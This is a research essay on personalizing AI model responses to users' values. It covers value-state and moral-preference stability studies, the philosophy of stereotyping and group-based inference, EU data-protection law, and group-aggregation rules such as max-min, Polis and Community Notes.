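*Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports* (Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues, 2019) measured value states as they occurred. An app prompted 374 Polish people seven times a day for seven days. The participants were 24 years old on average, and 79% were women. At each prompt, they wrote what they had been doing for the past 15 minutes and reported whether they had chosen to do it. They then rated, from 1 to 4, how important each of nine values had been to them during the activity. The question about hedonism, for example, asked how important it was to "enjoy yourself".

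For each value, the researchers picked the freely chosen activities with the highest ratings, after adjusting for how highly each person rated values overall. Travelling in a vehicle made up 21% of the activities in which avoiding danger mattered most, and watching television made up 23% of those in which enjoyment mattered most. Cooking was the most common activity when people most wanted to help someone they cared about.

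A person's activity often doesn't reveal which value they are pursuing. Physical exercise accounted for about a tenth of the top activities for each of achievement, excitement and avoiding danger. One person may run to beat a rival and another to protect their health, so an assistant that knows only that a user wants a running plan doesn't know which value it should serve.

The study used one short question per value, and some questions fit the theory loosely. For example, Schwartz's value of power over resources was worded as "gain some advantage for yourself". Eating and sleeping then came near the top of the list, although neither has much to do with controlling resources.

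Value states varied more within people than between them, according to Skimina's summary of the 2018 analysis, so more than half of the variance came from differences between the same person's ratings at different times. Personality states, such as how outgoing someone is at a given moment, also vary mostly within people. *Construal and Contact in Person–Situation Relations* (Bauditz, Gander and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that implies a within-person share of 67% to 82%. Some of this variation is measurement error, since a careless tap on the phone also counts as a change within the person.

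Skimina and colleagues analyzed 13,873 activities reported by participants, who had not chosen about 31% of them. They found that participants' value states followed Schwartz's circle, with opposing values rarely important together, during chosen activities but not during imposed ones. An assistant that learns from tasks set by a user's employer or teacher could therefore misread the user's values, because the user's choices may reflect what somebody else wants.

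### Shared shifts and personal shifts

A user needs different weights in different contexts only if contexts affect people differently, for instance if travelling makes one person cautious and another adventurous. A large within-person share of variation doesn't show this by itself, because the variation could come from shifts that everyone shares. If everyone cares more about safety while travelling, a pooled model can learn this from the text of travel requests, and each user's own weights can stay fixed. The phone study's activity results combine all participants' answers, so they mostly show shifts that many people share.

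Personality research provides some evidence that people differ in how they respond to the same situation. Bauditz and colleagues ran standardised online group sessions with 189 people, so participants faced much the same situation, but their personality states still varied with how they perceived the sessions. In a separate study of 1,596 people in daily life, the links between perceptions and personality states changed with who people were with, where they were and what they were doing, and some links reversed. If values work the same way, a router such as MiCRo's, which sets weights from the prompt, has only part of the relevant information. A prompt may mention a traffic jam without revealing whether the user finds it stressful or welcomes the time to listen to music.

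### Which values last

Value traits change too, but slowly, and the values people care about most seem to change least. Lake, Bardi and colleagues (2024), in *A Fundamental Difference in the Nature of Personal Values and Personality Traits*, surveyed 2,875 Australian adults twice, two years apart. Participants picked the most and least important value in each of 21 sets of five. The first and second scores for a value tended to correlate more strongly among people who gave it high importance than among people who gave it little. Personality traits did not show this pattern.

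Lake and colleagues suggest that people act more on values they prize, and that acting on a value strengthens it. In their earlier research, the correlation between valuing tradition and behaving traditionally a year later was 0.63 near the top of the importance scale and 0.22 near the bottom. The scoring may also raise the measured stability of important values, even if all values are equally stable. Scores ran from 0.25 to 4, with 1 for a value that someone picked as most and least important equally often, so scores could vary much more above 1 than below it.

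Still, the finding fits the responses of the PRISM participants, nearly all of whom stood by their wishes for an AI after two years. It suggests that a system can rely on old evidence about a user's strongest values for longer, and should be more willing to ask again about weaker ones.

### Which identity a person has in mind

Most people have several identities, such as parent, employee and citizen, and psychologists have tested whether bringing one to mind changes what people choose. Robyn LeBoeuf, Eldar Shafir and Julia Bayuk (2010) asked students questions that evoked either their scholarly or their social side. The students' later choices tended to shift towards the evoked identity. The researchers called this the problem of "alternating selves", because someone may choose under one identity and live with the result under another.

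Daniel Benjamin, James Choi and Joshua Strickland (2010) had participants choose between smaller payments of real money soon and larger ones later, after a questionnaire that did or didn't draw attention to their ethnicity, race or gender. Asian-American participants made more patient choices when the questions had drawn attention to their ethnicity. Black participants from non-immigrant families, but not those from immigrant families, made more patient choices when the questions had concerned race. Reminders of gender did not affect participants' patience or willingness to take risks.

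Researchers who study frame switching make a similar claim about people who know two cultures well. Ying-yi Hong and colleagues (2000) showed Hong Kong students either Chinese or American symbols, then asked them why one fish in a picture was swimming ahead of a group. Students who had seen Chinese symbols were more likely to attribute the fish's behaviour to the group's influence. But the experiment measured how people explain events, not what they value.

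Priming of this kind, in which a brief cue is supposed to change later behaviour, has a mixed record. Daphna Oyserman and Spike Lee (2008) combined many experiments that primed individualism or collectivism and found moderate effects on thinking styles but only small effects on values. Their review predates large-scale efforts to repeat well-known experiments, and studies published in that period probably overstate the effects. In 2014, the Many Labs project repeated 13 findings in 36 samples and found that a picture of the American flag had essentially no effect on political views, contrary to the original study. Reminding bankers of their profession made them more dishonest in one well-known experiment, but Zoe Rahwan and colleagues (2019) found no significant effect among bankers in the Middle East and Asia-Pacific region.

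Designers shouldn't assume that a passing mention of a user's nationality or job changes what that user wants. Acting in a role may change it, though. A manager writing a formal warning has duties and an audience that she doesn't have when writing to a friend, so she may want different help even if merely reminding people of their nationality or job turns out to have no effect.

### The same kidney case, asked again

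Before attributing a changed answer to context, a researcher needs to know how often answers change when the context stays the same. Two studies measured this with moral choices of the kind developers might use to train an AI. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as life expectancy after the transplant, number of child dependants, past drinking and time on the waiting list.

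The analysis covers 404 people who completed three to five sessions within about two weeks. Each session had 60 cases, six of which appeared twice in every session, with the order of the patients and features shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise them. Instability is the share of a person's answers to a repeated case that differ from their most common answer. It averaged 6% to 20%, depending on the case, and was lowest where nearly all the features favoured the same patient.

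These figures could arise without anyone's values changing. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a person with fixed preferences still sometimes picks the lower-scoring patient. A fixed lead of about 2.8 points for one patient would produce instability of 6%, and a lead of about 1.4 points would produce 20%. Such a person should also waver most on close calls, as both studies found.

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) was an earlier, smaller study, but it asked people to return for up to ten sessions. Among the 52 people in its main analysis, 12% to 14% of answers to three disputed cases differed from the person's usual answer, compared with 1% or less for three easy cases. Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main reason, because people took longer over their unusual answers, averaging 13.7 seconds in one disputed case compared with 9.1 for their usual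 answers.

Boerstler and colleagues also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions for all possible pairs of patients. Two models of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, only slightly more than the 73% for models of two different people. Much of this apparent inconsistency comes from the small number of cases in a session. When the researchers generated answers from a perfectly consistent rule, models trained on different sessions agreed on only 89% of pairs. Adding people's ordinary inconsistency on close calls would lower that figure further. A simulated person with fixed weights and realistic noise would therefore be a better benchmark for detecting real change.

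Keswani and colleagues split participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of the models fitted to each session. When a Bradley-Terry model was trained on each person's own choices, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people who were unstable on both measures than for people who were stable on both. The difference was 5 points for a GPT-2 model trained on everyone's pooled choices, but that model did worse than the personal ones for every group. Some difference is unavoidable, because no model can reliably predict someone who gives different answers to the same question.

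Two other results are better evidence that some people's preferences changed. Models trained on different sessions from the same person agreed slightly less the further apart in time the sessions were. For people who were unstable on both measures, a model trained on one session made more errors on later questions than on earlier ones in three of four tests. Steady noise would not produce these trends, but growing tiredness might.

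People with stable answers also relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been working out what they thought mattered most, in which case an AI should follow their later choices. Or they may have been saving effort, in which case the earlier, more careful choices are a better guide. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't tell which explanation is right from choices alone and need to ask people for their reasons.

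### Four causes of a changed answer

Suppose a doctor allocates a kidney to patient A in one session and to patient B in another. She may have found the case a close call (noise). She may have become convinced that time on the waiting list deserves more weight (a changed mind). The hospital may have become short of staff, which makes a complicated operation riskier (a different situation). Or she may have answered first as one patient's doctor and later as a member of a committee that sets rules for everyone (a different role).

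| Cause | Typical pattern | Data that would show it | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | Answers vary as much within a day as across weeks, mostly on close calls | Repeated questions, both minutes and weeks apart | Keep one group or one set of weights, and average the answers |
| Changed mind | Answers switch and stay switched | Dated answers over months, with the person's reasons | Reassign the user or refit the weights, with more emphasis on recent choices |
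| Different situation | Answers switch back when the earlier situation returns | Repeated questions in each situation, with the situation recorded | Let weights depend on context, or adjust them for all users if everyone shifts alike |
| Different role | Answers to the same case depend on the capacity in which the person answers | The same case, answered in each role | Let weights depend on the role, and ask the user when it is unclear |

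The kidney studies kept the cases and the instructions the same, so they mainly concern noise and changed minds. The order of the answers helps distinguish the two. A participant who completed five sessions answered each repeated case ten times. Six answers for A and four for B give an instability of 40% in any order, but a random order would put all the As together and all the Bs together only about 1% of the time, so a single switch from A to B is good evidence of a real change. The repeated-answer test for telling stable groups from indifference would miss such a change if both answers came from the same session.

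A real change of mind should also affect a person's answers to related questions. Maio, Pakizeh and colleagues, in *Changing, Priming, and Acting on Values*, found that when an experiment changed one set of values, compatible values became more important and opposing ones less so. So a person who comes to care more about fairness should change their answers to several cases in a consistent direction, which noise would rarely cause.

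If a user's preferences are constant but a system mistakes noise for change and uses only the latest 10 of 100 choices, its typical estimation error is about three times as large as it would be with all 100. With hard assignment, the same mistake could move the user back and forth between groups. If the system instead mistakes a real change for noise, it keeps serving values the user has given up. Showing the user both answers and asking which one they stand by would often settle the question faster than collecting more choices.

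A rough calculation shows when separate weights for each situation are worth estimating. Suppose the user's rate of picking frank replies differs by d between two topics, and the system has n choices on each. If the rates aren't close to 0% or 100%, estimating them separately is more accurate than using a single average when n is greater than roughly 1/(2d²). The user in the report's first worked example picks frank replies 73% of the time on work questions and 35% on family questions, so about four choices on each topic are enough. For a user whose rates differ by only ten percentage points, separate weights start to help only after about 50 choices on each topic. With fewer choices, fixed weights would serve that user better, even though their preferences depend on context.

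Roles are harder to handle because the wording of a request may not reveal them. A head teacher who asks whether a school should ban phones could be writing school policy or deciding what to allow her own child. A prompt-based router would assign the same weights in both cases because the wording is the same. Her past choices help only if the system recorded the role in which she made them. If the answer depends on her role, the assistant has to ask her which one applies.

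## When is it wrong to treat a user as a member of a group?

An assistant can't ask about everything, so it often has to fill gaps with what it has learned about people like the user. Suppose a woman with a Pakistani name asks for an office party menu, and the assistant leaves out pork and wine without mentioning it. She might object even if the guess suits her. Philosophers disagree about what her complaint would be, and the answer affects whether a designer could avoid the problem by replacing group labels with membership weights or embeddings.

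### What is wrong with stereotypes

*Stereotypes And Stereotyping* (Blum, 2004) defines stereotypes as false or misleading generalisations about groups, held so rigidly that contrary evidence barely affects them. Blum argues that all stereotypes are bad in some ways, even flattering ones. People who hold them overlook what is distinctive about individual members and how much the group varies. They also see the group as more different from themselves than it is, which he calls moral distancing. As a result, teachers who assume that Asian American students do well may fail to notice the ones who are struggling.

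A developer could reply that a statistical model isn't rigid, because new data changes its predictions. By Blum's definition, an accurate generalisation that someone is willing to revise isn't a stereotype. But Blum thinks people can misuse accurate generalisations too. When he wrote, Latino students had the highest dropout rate of any major ethnic group in the United States. In his view, a teacher shouldn't treat a particular Latino student as likely to drop out, but might reasonably watch more closely for signs of trouble and step in earlier. Similarly, a user's name might justify asking whether any guests avoid pork or alcohol, but not silently leaving them off the menu. (Asking every party host the same question would be better still.)

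*Failing to Treat Persons as Individuals* (Beeghly, 2018) defines stereotyping neutrally, as any judgment of a person based on real or apparent group membership. *What is a Stereotype?* defends this definition at length. Much stereotyping is harmless by this definition. For example, a five-year-old who loses her mother in a shop and expects someone in a uniform to help is stereotyping that person, but nobody would blame her.

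In *What's Wrong with Stereotyping?* (2025), Beeghly doubts that any single feature separates bad stereotyping from the harmless kind. She argues that prejudice, harm, disrespect, inequality and lost freedom tend to occur together but don't always. Puddifoot (2026), discussing the book in *Book Review*, objects that this account can't settle disputes. Two people may disagree about whether a remark was disrespectful, or whether its benefits outweighed the disrespect, and the theory gives them no way to decide who is right. That is a serious gap, but the list is still useful for testing an assistant because it implies that accurate guesses about a user can be harmful or disrespectful.

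### Treating people as individuals

In 1965, managers at Dewey's, a lunch counter in Philadelphia, told staff to turn away troublemakers, and staff then refused to serve anyone who looked queer. More than 150 people joined a sit-in, and a gay rights group handed out leaflets stressing each person's worth and behavior. Beeghly points out that this complaint would stand even if queer customers were rowdier on average.

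Every prediction about a person draws on information about other people. *Differences that make a difference* gives the example of an ambitious young woman whom an employer passes over because women more often leave jobs to raise children. She protests, "Don't judge me by my group!", but the paper describes profiling as a universal feature of human thinking. Even predictions based on a user's own choices depend on a reward model trained on other people's choices. Treating people as individuals must therefore mean something other than refusing to generalise.

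Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen proposed in 2011 that treating someone as an individual means using all the relevant, reasonably available information about them, statistical or not. Hard assignment usually fails this test. Once a user who picks frank replies seven times in ten is assigned to group A, the system treats her exactly like a member who always picks them, although it has the data to tell the two apart. A pooled model uses no groups, but it does even worse because it ignores everything about the user.

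Beeghly objects that some bigots would pass the test. A man raised in an isolated sect rides a bus past the protest at Dewey's and thinks of the protesters as degenerates. He may have no reasonable way to learn more about them, yet he has done something wrong. The test also doesn't explain why we owe people this attention, since someone can ignore available information about a cup without wronging the cup. The test could also encourage intrusive systems. An assistant that read all of a user's email would have more relevant information, but many users would rather accept a cruder guess.

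Eidelson (2020), in *Respect, Individualism, and Colorblindness*, argues that people, unlike objects, are autonomous, meaning that they make their own choices and partly shape who they become. Respecting someone as an individual therefore requires giving reasonable weight to evidence of those choices when it is relevant and available. A bar association fails to do this if it rejects an applicant over an old conviction despite obvious evidence of rehabilitation. Eidelson objects to statistical inference only when it displaces evidence of how people have shaped their own lives.

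Suppose a user has mentioned Catholic subjects in hundreds of messages and then tells the assistant that she has left the Church. A system that treats this as one more message may go on predicting Catholic preferences for months. It arguably passes Lippert-Rasmussen's test, because it has used all the available information, but it fails Eidelson's, because a decision about how to live deserves more weight than a passing mention. Mixed membership wouldn't fix this unless the system also learned which statements matter most.

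Munch and Knudsen, in *Treating People as Individuals and as Members of Groups*, argue that locking someone up disregards their autonomy without obviously ignoring their individuality, so respecting autonomy and treating someone as an individual can't be the same thing. They propose that the evidence used to judge a person should bear on how that person acts on their own beliefs, desires and intentions. A father who grabs someone in a white coat in an emergency room has good evidence, because being a doctor explains both the coat and the ability to help. A college official who rejects an applicant because his name suggests an ethnic group with a higher crime rate does not have good evidence, because membership of the group doesn't explain how the applicant will act. This test could also apply to clusters found in data, where a shared goal, such as learning to write better, is a more respectful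 basis for prediction than a shared postcode.

### Can an accurate guess wrong someone?

In *The Wrongs of Racist Beliefs*, Basu describes Spencer, a waiter who expects a Black diner to tip worse than white diners and cites studies that found such a difference on average. She grants, for the sake of argument, that Spencer has read the evidence correctly and bears no ill will, but argues that he still wrongs the diner through what he believes, not only through how he might act. Basu's *What We Epistemically Owe To Each Other* opens with a similar insult, in which a man at a restaurant mistakes a fellow diner for a waiter and complains about his water.

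Marušić and White (2018) explain in *How Can Beliefs Wrong?* why the idea that a belief can wrong someone is puzzling. Moral considerations have no bearing on whether a belief is true, and poor evidence already seems reason enough not to hold it.

Some critics think that what seems like a moral fault in such cases is a fault in reasoning. Suppose 40% of one group and 30% of another tip badly. A waiter who expects a bad tip from everyone in the first group will be wrong about 60% of them. Georgi Gardiner argues that whenever a belief like this is a moral mistake, it is also a mistake about the evidence, and that the evidential mistake explains the moral one. This explains well what is wrong with Spencer's confident prediction, but it doesn't cover a cautious system that predicts only a 40% chance of a bad tip.

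Other philosophers accept moral encroachment, the view that higher moral stakes can raise the amount of evidence a belief needs. In *There Is No Such Thing As Doxastic Wrongdoing*, Enoch and Spectre discuss a recovering drinker who comes home smelling of wine that a colleague spilled. Under moral encroachment, the drinker's partner needs stronger evidence to believe in a relapse than in a return to nail-biting. But suppose the partner only becomes more confident that there was a relapse, going from 10% to 80%. Enoch and Spectre think this would hurt in much the same way, even though the partner has only responded to evidence. They conclude that beliefs themselves don't wrong anyone, and that the real wrongs are in related conduct, such as not waiting for an explanation.

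If they are right about the hurt, changing a label from "Muslim" to "80% Muslim" does not answer most of the objection. Sarah Moss offers a possible response in *Probabilistic Knowledge* (2018), which extends moral encroachment to probabilities. On her view, even a probability estimate can fall short of knowledge if the person making it ignores the possibility that someone is an exception. But an 80% estimate already allows for one exception in five.

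The dispute over whether beliefs can wrong someone matters less for software than for people. One reason to doubt that they can is that people can't simply choose what to believe, but a company does choose whether its system computes, stores and uses a label. Those choices are actions, and everyone in the debate agrees that actions can be wrong. A designer can also require more certainty before the system acts when the stakes are higher, without changing the estimate itself. ChatGPT's age prediction, for example, is meant to require more certainty before it treats someone as an adult.

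If acting on a wrong guess does 19 times as much harm as acting on a right one does good, an assistant should act only when it is more than 95% sure. It can then keep an honest estimate of 80% without acting on it. But the threshold protects only people about whom the guess would be wrong. A diner who does tip badly might still resent Spencer's reason for expecting it. Whatever the threshold, the designer could address that complaint only by leaving the inference out altogether.

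### One identity or many

Amartya Sen's *Identity and Violence* (2006) objects to reducing people to one group, even a group they really belong to. Sen remembers Kader Mia, a Muslim labourer in Dhaka who went out to find work in 1944 because his family had nothing to eat. Hindu rioters knifed and killed him. They saw only his religion, although he was also a poor worker, like most of the victims on both sides.

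Sen argues that everyone belongs to many groups, that none of them matters most in every situation, and that people should reason about how much weight to give each. Communitarian philosophers such as Michael Sandel argue that people discover some of their deepest attachments rather than choose them. Sen accepts that choice is limited, including by how others classify us, but maintains that we still have some. Even someone born into a religion has to decide what to do when it conflicts with her duties as a doctor.

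Hard assignment to one group for every purpose is close to what Sen condemns. Membership weights allow several groups, but an algorithm sets them from past behaviour, so the user has no more say over which groups take priority than under hard assignment. Making the weights add up to one also forces a trade-off between groups that the user may not feel. If she becomes more devout, her total weight in other groups has to fall, even if she is as committed to science as before.

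### Are softer representations fairer?

A hard label is crude, but users can at least understand it and object to it, provided the company shows it to them. For example, adults whom ChatGPT mistakes for teenagers can contest that label.

Membership weights avoid assigning each person to a single group, but they can preserve the belief that each group has a fixed inner nature. In 1892, a detective in Louisiana arrested Homer Plessy for sitting in a whites-only railway carriage, even though Plessy was considered seven-eighths white under the racial classifications of the time. That fraction assumed that pure races exist. Calling a user "70% traditionalist" similarly suggests that pure traditionalists exist, when the prototype may be a mathematical convenience that resembles nobody.

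Weights can also be harder to dispute than labels. A user can deny being a traditionalist, but has little basis for arguing that a weight of 0.7 should be 0.6. Sometimes no single weight is correct, because the choice of prototypes is partly a convention.

Embeddings can encode groups without naming them. In 2013, Michal Kosinski, David Stillwell and Thore Graepel published a study of the Facebook Likes of about 58,000 volunteers. They reduced each person's Likes to 100 numbers, much as an embedding does, and used those numbers to predict personal traits. Given one person from each group, their model could tell Black users from white users 95% of the time, Democrats from Republicans 85% of the time, and gay men from straight men 88% of the time, even though few of the gay users had liked anything explicitly gay.

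An assistant that uses such numbers could treat gay users differently without any engineer intending it. Deleting sexual orientation from the data wouldn't prevent this, because users' other choices carry much of the same information. An auditor could train a second model to predict the trait from the embedding, but that requires data from people who have disclosed the trait, which the company may have hoped not to collect. A written summary of the user is easier to check, but only for traits that the summary mentions.

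### When ignoring a group is the mistake

An assistant that ignores groups altogether still has defaults, and those defaults suit some people better than others. Peter and Devlin (2025) argue in *Decentralising LLM Alignment* that current training mostly reflects the preferences of a narrow reference group. For everyone else, the possible harms include erasure, where a model consistently omits their perspectives, and reification, where it reduces their identity to a rigid stereotype. Correcting one can cause the other. If an assistant overlooks Hindu users by never including Diwali in lists of autumn holidays, a fix that makes it mention Diwali to everyone with an Indian name would stereotype those users.

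*The Indignities of Color Blindness* argues that ignoring race can itself be demeaning. If officials may consider every part of an applicant's background except race, they treat racial identity as inferior to other identities. Eidelson agrees that respect sometimes requires attention to race. When race affects people's options, an evaluator who ignores it may misunderstand what their choices reveal about them.

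People can also act as a group, and Munch and Knudsen argue that others should recognise this. In one of their examples, a conservative union of African American students arranges to meet a dean. The union's website, which the dean has read, opposes the university's new diversity policy. The dean still greets the students by saying that a group like theirs will surely appreciate the policy. The dean has overlooked the position the union took as a group, more than any student's individual views. An assistant drafting a letter for a trade union or a church could make a similar mistake by relying on the personal values of whoever is typing.

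When a user has stated a group membership that is relevant to the request, ignoring it is hard to defend. Someone who says she is deaf and asks how to prepare for a job interview shouldn't get a page of advice on tone of voice. Using a membership the user hasn't mentioned is much harder to justify, because the guess may be wrong or the user may have kept it private on purpose.

### When a label changes the user

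People can also become more like the group a system puts them in. The philosopher Ian Hacking used the term "looping effects" for changes in people that result from how others classify them. Christopher Summers, Robert Smith and Rebecca Reczek (2016) found that people who believed an advertiser had targeted them because of their browsing tended to adjust how they saw themselves to fit the ad. An ad for a green product, for instance, could make them feel more environmentally conscious. The effect depended on the implied label having some connection to their past behaviour, as an assistant's guesses usually would. But these experiments measured short-term reactions to ads, so they are limited evidence about the effects of months of conversation with an assistant.

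A calculation shows how such an effect could create groups. Suppose one user picks frank replies 55% of the time and another picks them 45% of the time. The assistant always sends the style each user picks more often, and each week their preferences move 5% of the remaining distance towards what they see. After 20 weeks, the first user picks frank replies 84% of the time and the second 16%. Two users who started with nearly the same preferences now look like members of opposite groups. The system's predictions have also become more accurate, so a developer who tracks only accuracy would count this as a success.

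Membership weights and embeddings wouldn't prevent the drift, because it comes from always sending the higher-scoring reply. If the assistant instead varied its style in proportion to each user's choices, that user's preferences would stay about the same on average.

Labels can also set a standard for people to meet. *An Account of Normative Stereotyping* discusses stereotypes about what legitimate members of a group ought to be like. An assistant that begins an answer with "as a conservative, you'll probably want lower taxes" is making a prediction, but it may also suggest to a user who disagrees that she isn't a proper conservative.

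### Group privacy

Profiling can affect people who didn't consent to it, even if everyone who is profiled did. *Group Privacy* (2017), edited by Linnet Taylor, Luciano Floridi and Bart van der Sloot, draws attention to groups that algorithms create, whose members may not know that they belong and so can't organise or object. One person's data also helps a system make guesses about others. In PAL, all users' choices shape the prototypes, so if a few members of a small religious community disclose their preferences, the system may get better at guessing what other members want.

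Discrimination law usually protects only listed traits, such as race and religion. Sandra Wachter (2022) points out that algorithms can also sort people by unprotected traits, such as owning a dog, or by patterns that nobody can interpret. Most such sorting is harmless in a chat about recipes, but it could matter a great deal in a loan decision.

### The law in the European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as automated processing that evaluates aspects of a person, including their preferences and interests. Hard labels, membership weights and embeddings can all count as profiling when a company links them to an identifiable user.

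Article 9 prohibits companies from processing data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, or data about their health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent. A user who mentions their religion in a chat has probably not given explicit consent for the company to build a profile around it.

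The EU Court of Justice has applied Article 9 of the GDPR to indirect inferences. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online. The court held that publishing the name of someone's partner can indirectly reveal their sexual orientation, so Article 9 applied. In a 2023 case about Meta, the court added that the article's prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, it treated orders for medicines as health data even though it was only probable that the customers would take the medicines themselves.

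Under these rulings, a company is unlikely to avoid Article 9 by replacing "Muslim" with "80% Muslim", or by showing that the guess was wrong. Whether Article 9 covers embeddings is less clear. A broad reading would cover any embedding from which someone could deduce a sensitive trait, which might include most of them, but none of these cases concerned an embedding.

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing, including profiling, if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent, but when the exception is a contract or consent, people can demand human review and contest the decision. Refusing someone credit would count as a significant effect, but a chatbot's tone probably wouldn't. In its 2023 SCHUFA ruling, the EU's Court of Justice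 held that an automated credit score is itself such a decision if a lender relies heavily on it. By analogy, a membership weight might qualify if an employer relied on it to reject applicants. In less serious cases, users can still request their data, correct errors and often object to profiling.

The EU's AI Act adds a narrower ban, in force since February 2025, on systems that use biometric data to infer an individual's race, religion, political opinions or sexual orientation. The ban would probably cover an assistant that guessed users' race from their voices, but not one that guessed it from their written messages.

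The Act also places extra duties on high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit. A system on the Act's list of high-risk uses always counts as high-risk if it profiles people, but a general chat assistant isn't added to that list merely because it adapts to its users. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for other high-risk systems.

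As adopted in 2024, the Act lets developers of high-risk systems process sensitive data when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Commission's draft of the 2026 amendment extended this permission to other AI systems. Such permission would help auditors get the data they need to test embeddings.

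## How does the choice of groups decide whose values prevail in a shared model?

When one assistant serves everyone, its designer must choose a single way of responding. How the designer divides people into groups can change that choice, even if nobody's preferences change.

Suppose half of a population is young and half is old, and half of each age group lives in cities. Policy X is worth 10 to everyone in a city and 2 to everyone in the countryside, while policy Y is worth 5 to everyone. Under the max-min rule, which picks the policy that is best for the worst-off group, the result depends on whether people are grouped by age or by where they live.

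| Grouping | Worst-off group's average under X | Worst-off group's average under Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| By age | 6 | 5 | X |
| By place | 2 | 5 | Y |
| By age and place (four groups) | 2 | 5 | Y |

Both age groups are half urban, so their averages don't show how badly rural people do under X. More generally, a group's average is never lower than the average of its worst-off subgroup. Dividing groups further can therefore lower the worst-off group's score but never raise it. This makes the rule more protective of small minorities but also more sensitive to errors in estimating what they want.

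Mixed membership may describe these people's lives better, but it can remove the protection that the rural half had under hard assignment. Suppose the designer still groups by place, but gives each rural person a 60% share in the rural group and each city person a 40% share, perhaps because many people commute. The rural group's average under X is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 10 = 5.2, so the rule picks X.

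### How much each person counts

People who belong to several groups can also gain influence. Suppose a town has 100 residents, 40 of whom are also the only parents and the only union members. If the designer counts everyone once per group, those 40 people hold 120 of the 180 memberships, or two thirds of the influence.

Membership weights that add up to one for each person give everyone equal influence only if each group counts in proportion to its total membership weight. With such weights, each of the 40 has a third of a share in each group. If the designer averages the three groups equally, the 40 still have 73% of the influence, because they are the only members of two of the groups.

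The max-min rule sets group weights too, though less visibly. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, show that it amounts to maximising a weighted average of the groups' rewards, with the weights that make the best achievable average as low as possible. Their method starts with a separate assistant for each group and combines them into one:

P(reply) ∝ P₁(reply)^λ₁ × P₂(reply)^λ₂ × … × P_K(reply)^λ_K

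Here Pₖ is the probability that group k's assistant gives the reply, and λₖ is the group's weight. Because the probabilities multiply, any group with a positive weight can veto a reply its assistant would never give.

MPO also puts the groups' rewards on a common scale, in effect measuring how far each group falls short of what its own ideal assistant would achieve. This changes the result in the earlier example. If X and Y are the only options, city people lose 5 under Y and rural people lose 3 under X. Minimising the largest loss therefore selects X, even when the designer groups people by place.

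### Polis: agreement across clusters

Polis is an open-source platform for public consultation. Participants vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and can submit their own. Taiwan used it in the vTaiwan process when deciding how to regulate Uber. Anthropic, which develops Claude, used it with about 1,000 American adults to draft principles for a language model.

The software places participants on a two-dimensional map that captures the main differences in their votes, then uses k-means to assign each person to one cluster. For each statement, it estimates the chance that a member of cluster g agrees as

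P_g = (A_g + 1) / (S_g + 2)

where A_g is the number of members who agreed and S_g is the number who voted. Multiplying these estimates across clusters gives the statement's group-informed consensus:

C = P₁ × P₂ × … × P_G

This score favours statements with support in every cluster, whatever the clusters' sizes, but it also depends on the number of clusters. Suppose 95% of one cluster and 50% of another agree with a first statement, while 70% and 65% agree with a second. The first statement scores higher, by 0.475 to 0.455. If Polis split the second cluster into two with identical views, the second statement would score higher, by 0.30 to 0.24, without anyone changing a vote.

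The number of clusters is fairly arbitrary in practice. Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, analysed 119 Polis conversations and recomputed the number of clusters from the final votes in 112 of them. The result matched the number Polis had reported in only 70. Polis starts each round of clustering from the previous round's result, so its final clusters depend partly on the order in which votes arrived. It also always produces two to five clusters, so it will report a divide even if there isn't one. Gelauff recommends that organisers rerun the analysis themselves, but doesn't argue that the recomputed numbers are more accurate.

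Early voters also have extra influence. Other things being equal, Polis's current rule for choosing which statement to show next gives a statement with ten "agree" votes 121 times the priority of one with ten "disagree" votes. A statement that the first few voters dislike may never reach the people who would have supported it.

There is little evidence on whether participants find the results representative. Gelauff cites a 2024 randomised trial in which people felt better represented by a summary from a social choice algorithm than by Polis's summary.

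### Community Notes: agreement across an axis

Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on X, gives each rater a position on a continuous axis instead of a cluster. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to posts, and others rate the notes as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). The core model predicts rater u's rating of note n as

rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

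where μ is a baseline for all ratings, iᵤ is the rater's generosity, and fᵤ and fₙ are the positions of the rater and the note. The remaining term, iₙ, is the note's helpfulness after allowing for viewpoint. In the original algorithm, which *Birdwatch* (2022) describes, a note needed an iₙ of at least 0.40 for publication. X still uses that threshold, along with other checks.

Suppose 90% of raters are at +1 and 10% are at −1, and μ + iᵤ is 0.4 for everyone. A partisan note with iₙ = 0.1 and fₙ = 0.4 gets 0.9 from the majority and 0.1 from the minority. A neutral note with iₙ = 0.42 and fₙ = 0 gets 0.82 from both. Both notes have an average rating of 0.82, but only the neutral one passes.

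This result depends on where the axis has its zero point, because iₙ describes how a rater at zero would see the note. The ratings alone don't determine that point. If zero were moved to the average rater's position, 0.8, all the model's predictions could stay the same, but the partisan note's iₙ would rise to 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.42 and the note would pass. Only the training penalty on large values fixes the zero point, and that penalty is five times as heavy for iᵤ and iₙ as for positions. A continuous axis therefore needs no boundaries between groups, but the designer's penalty settings still influence which viewpoint counts as neutral.

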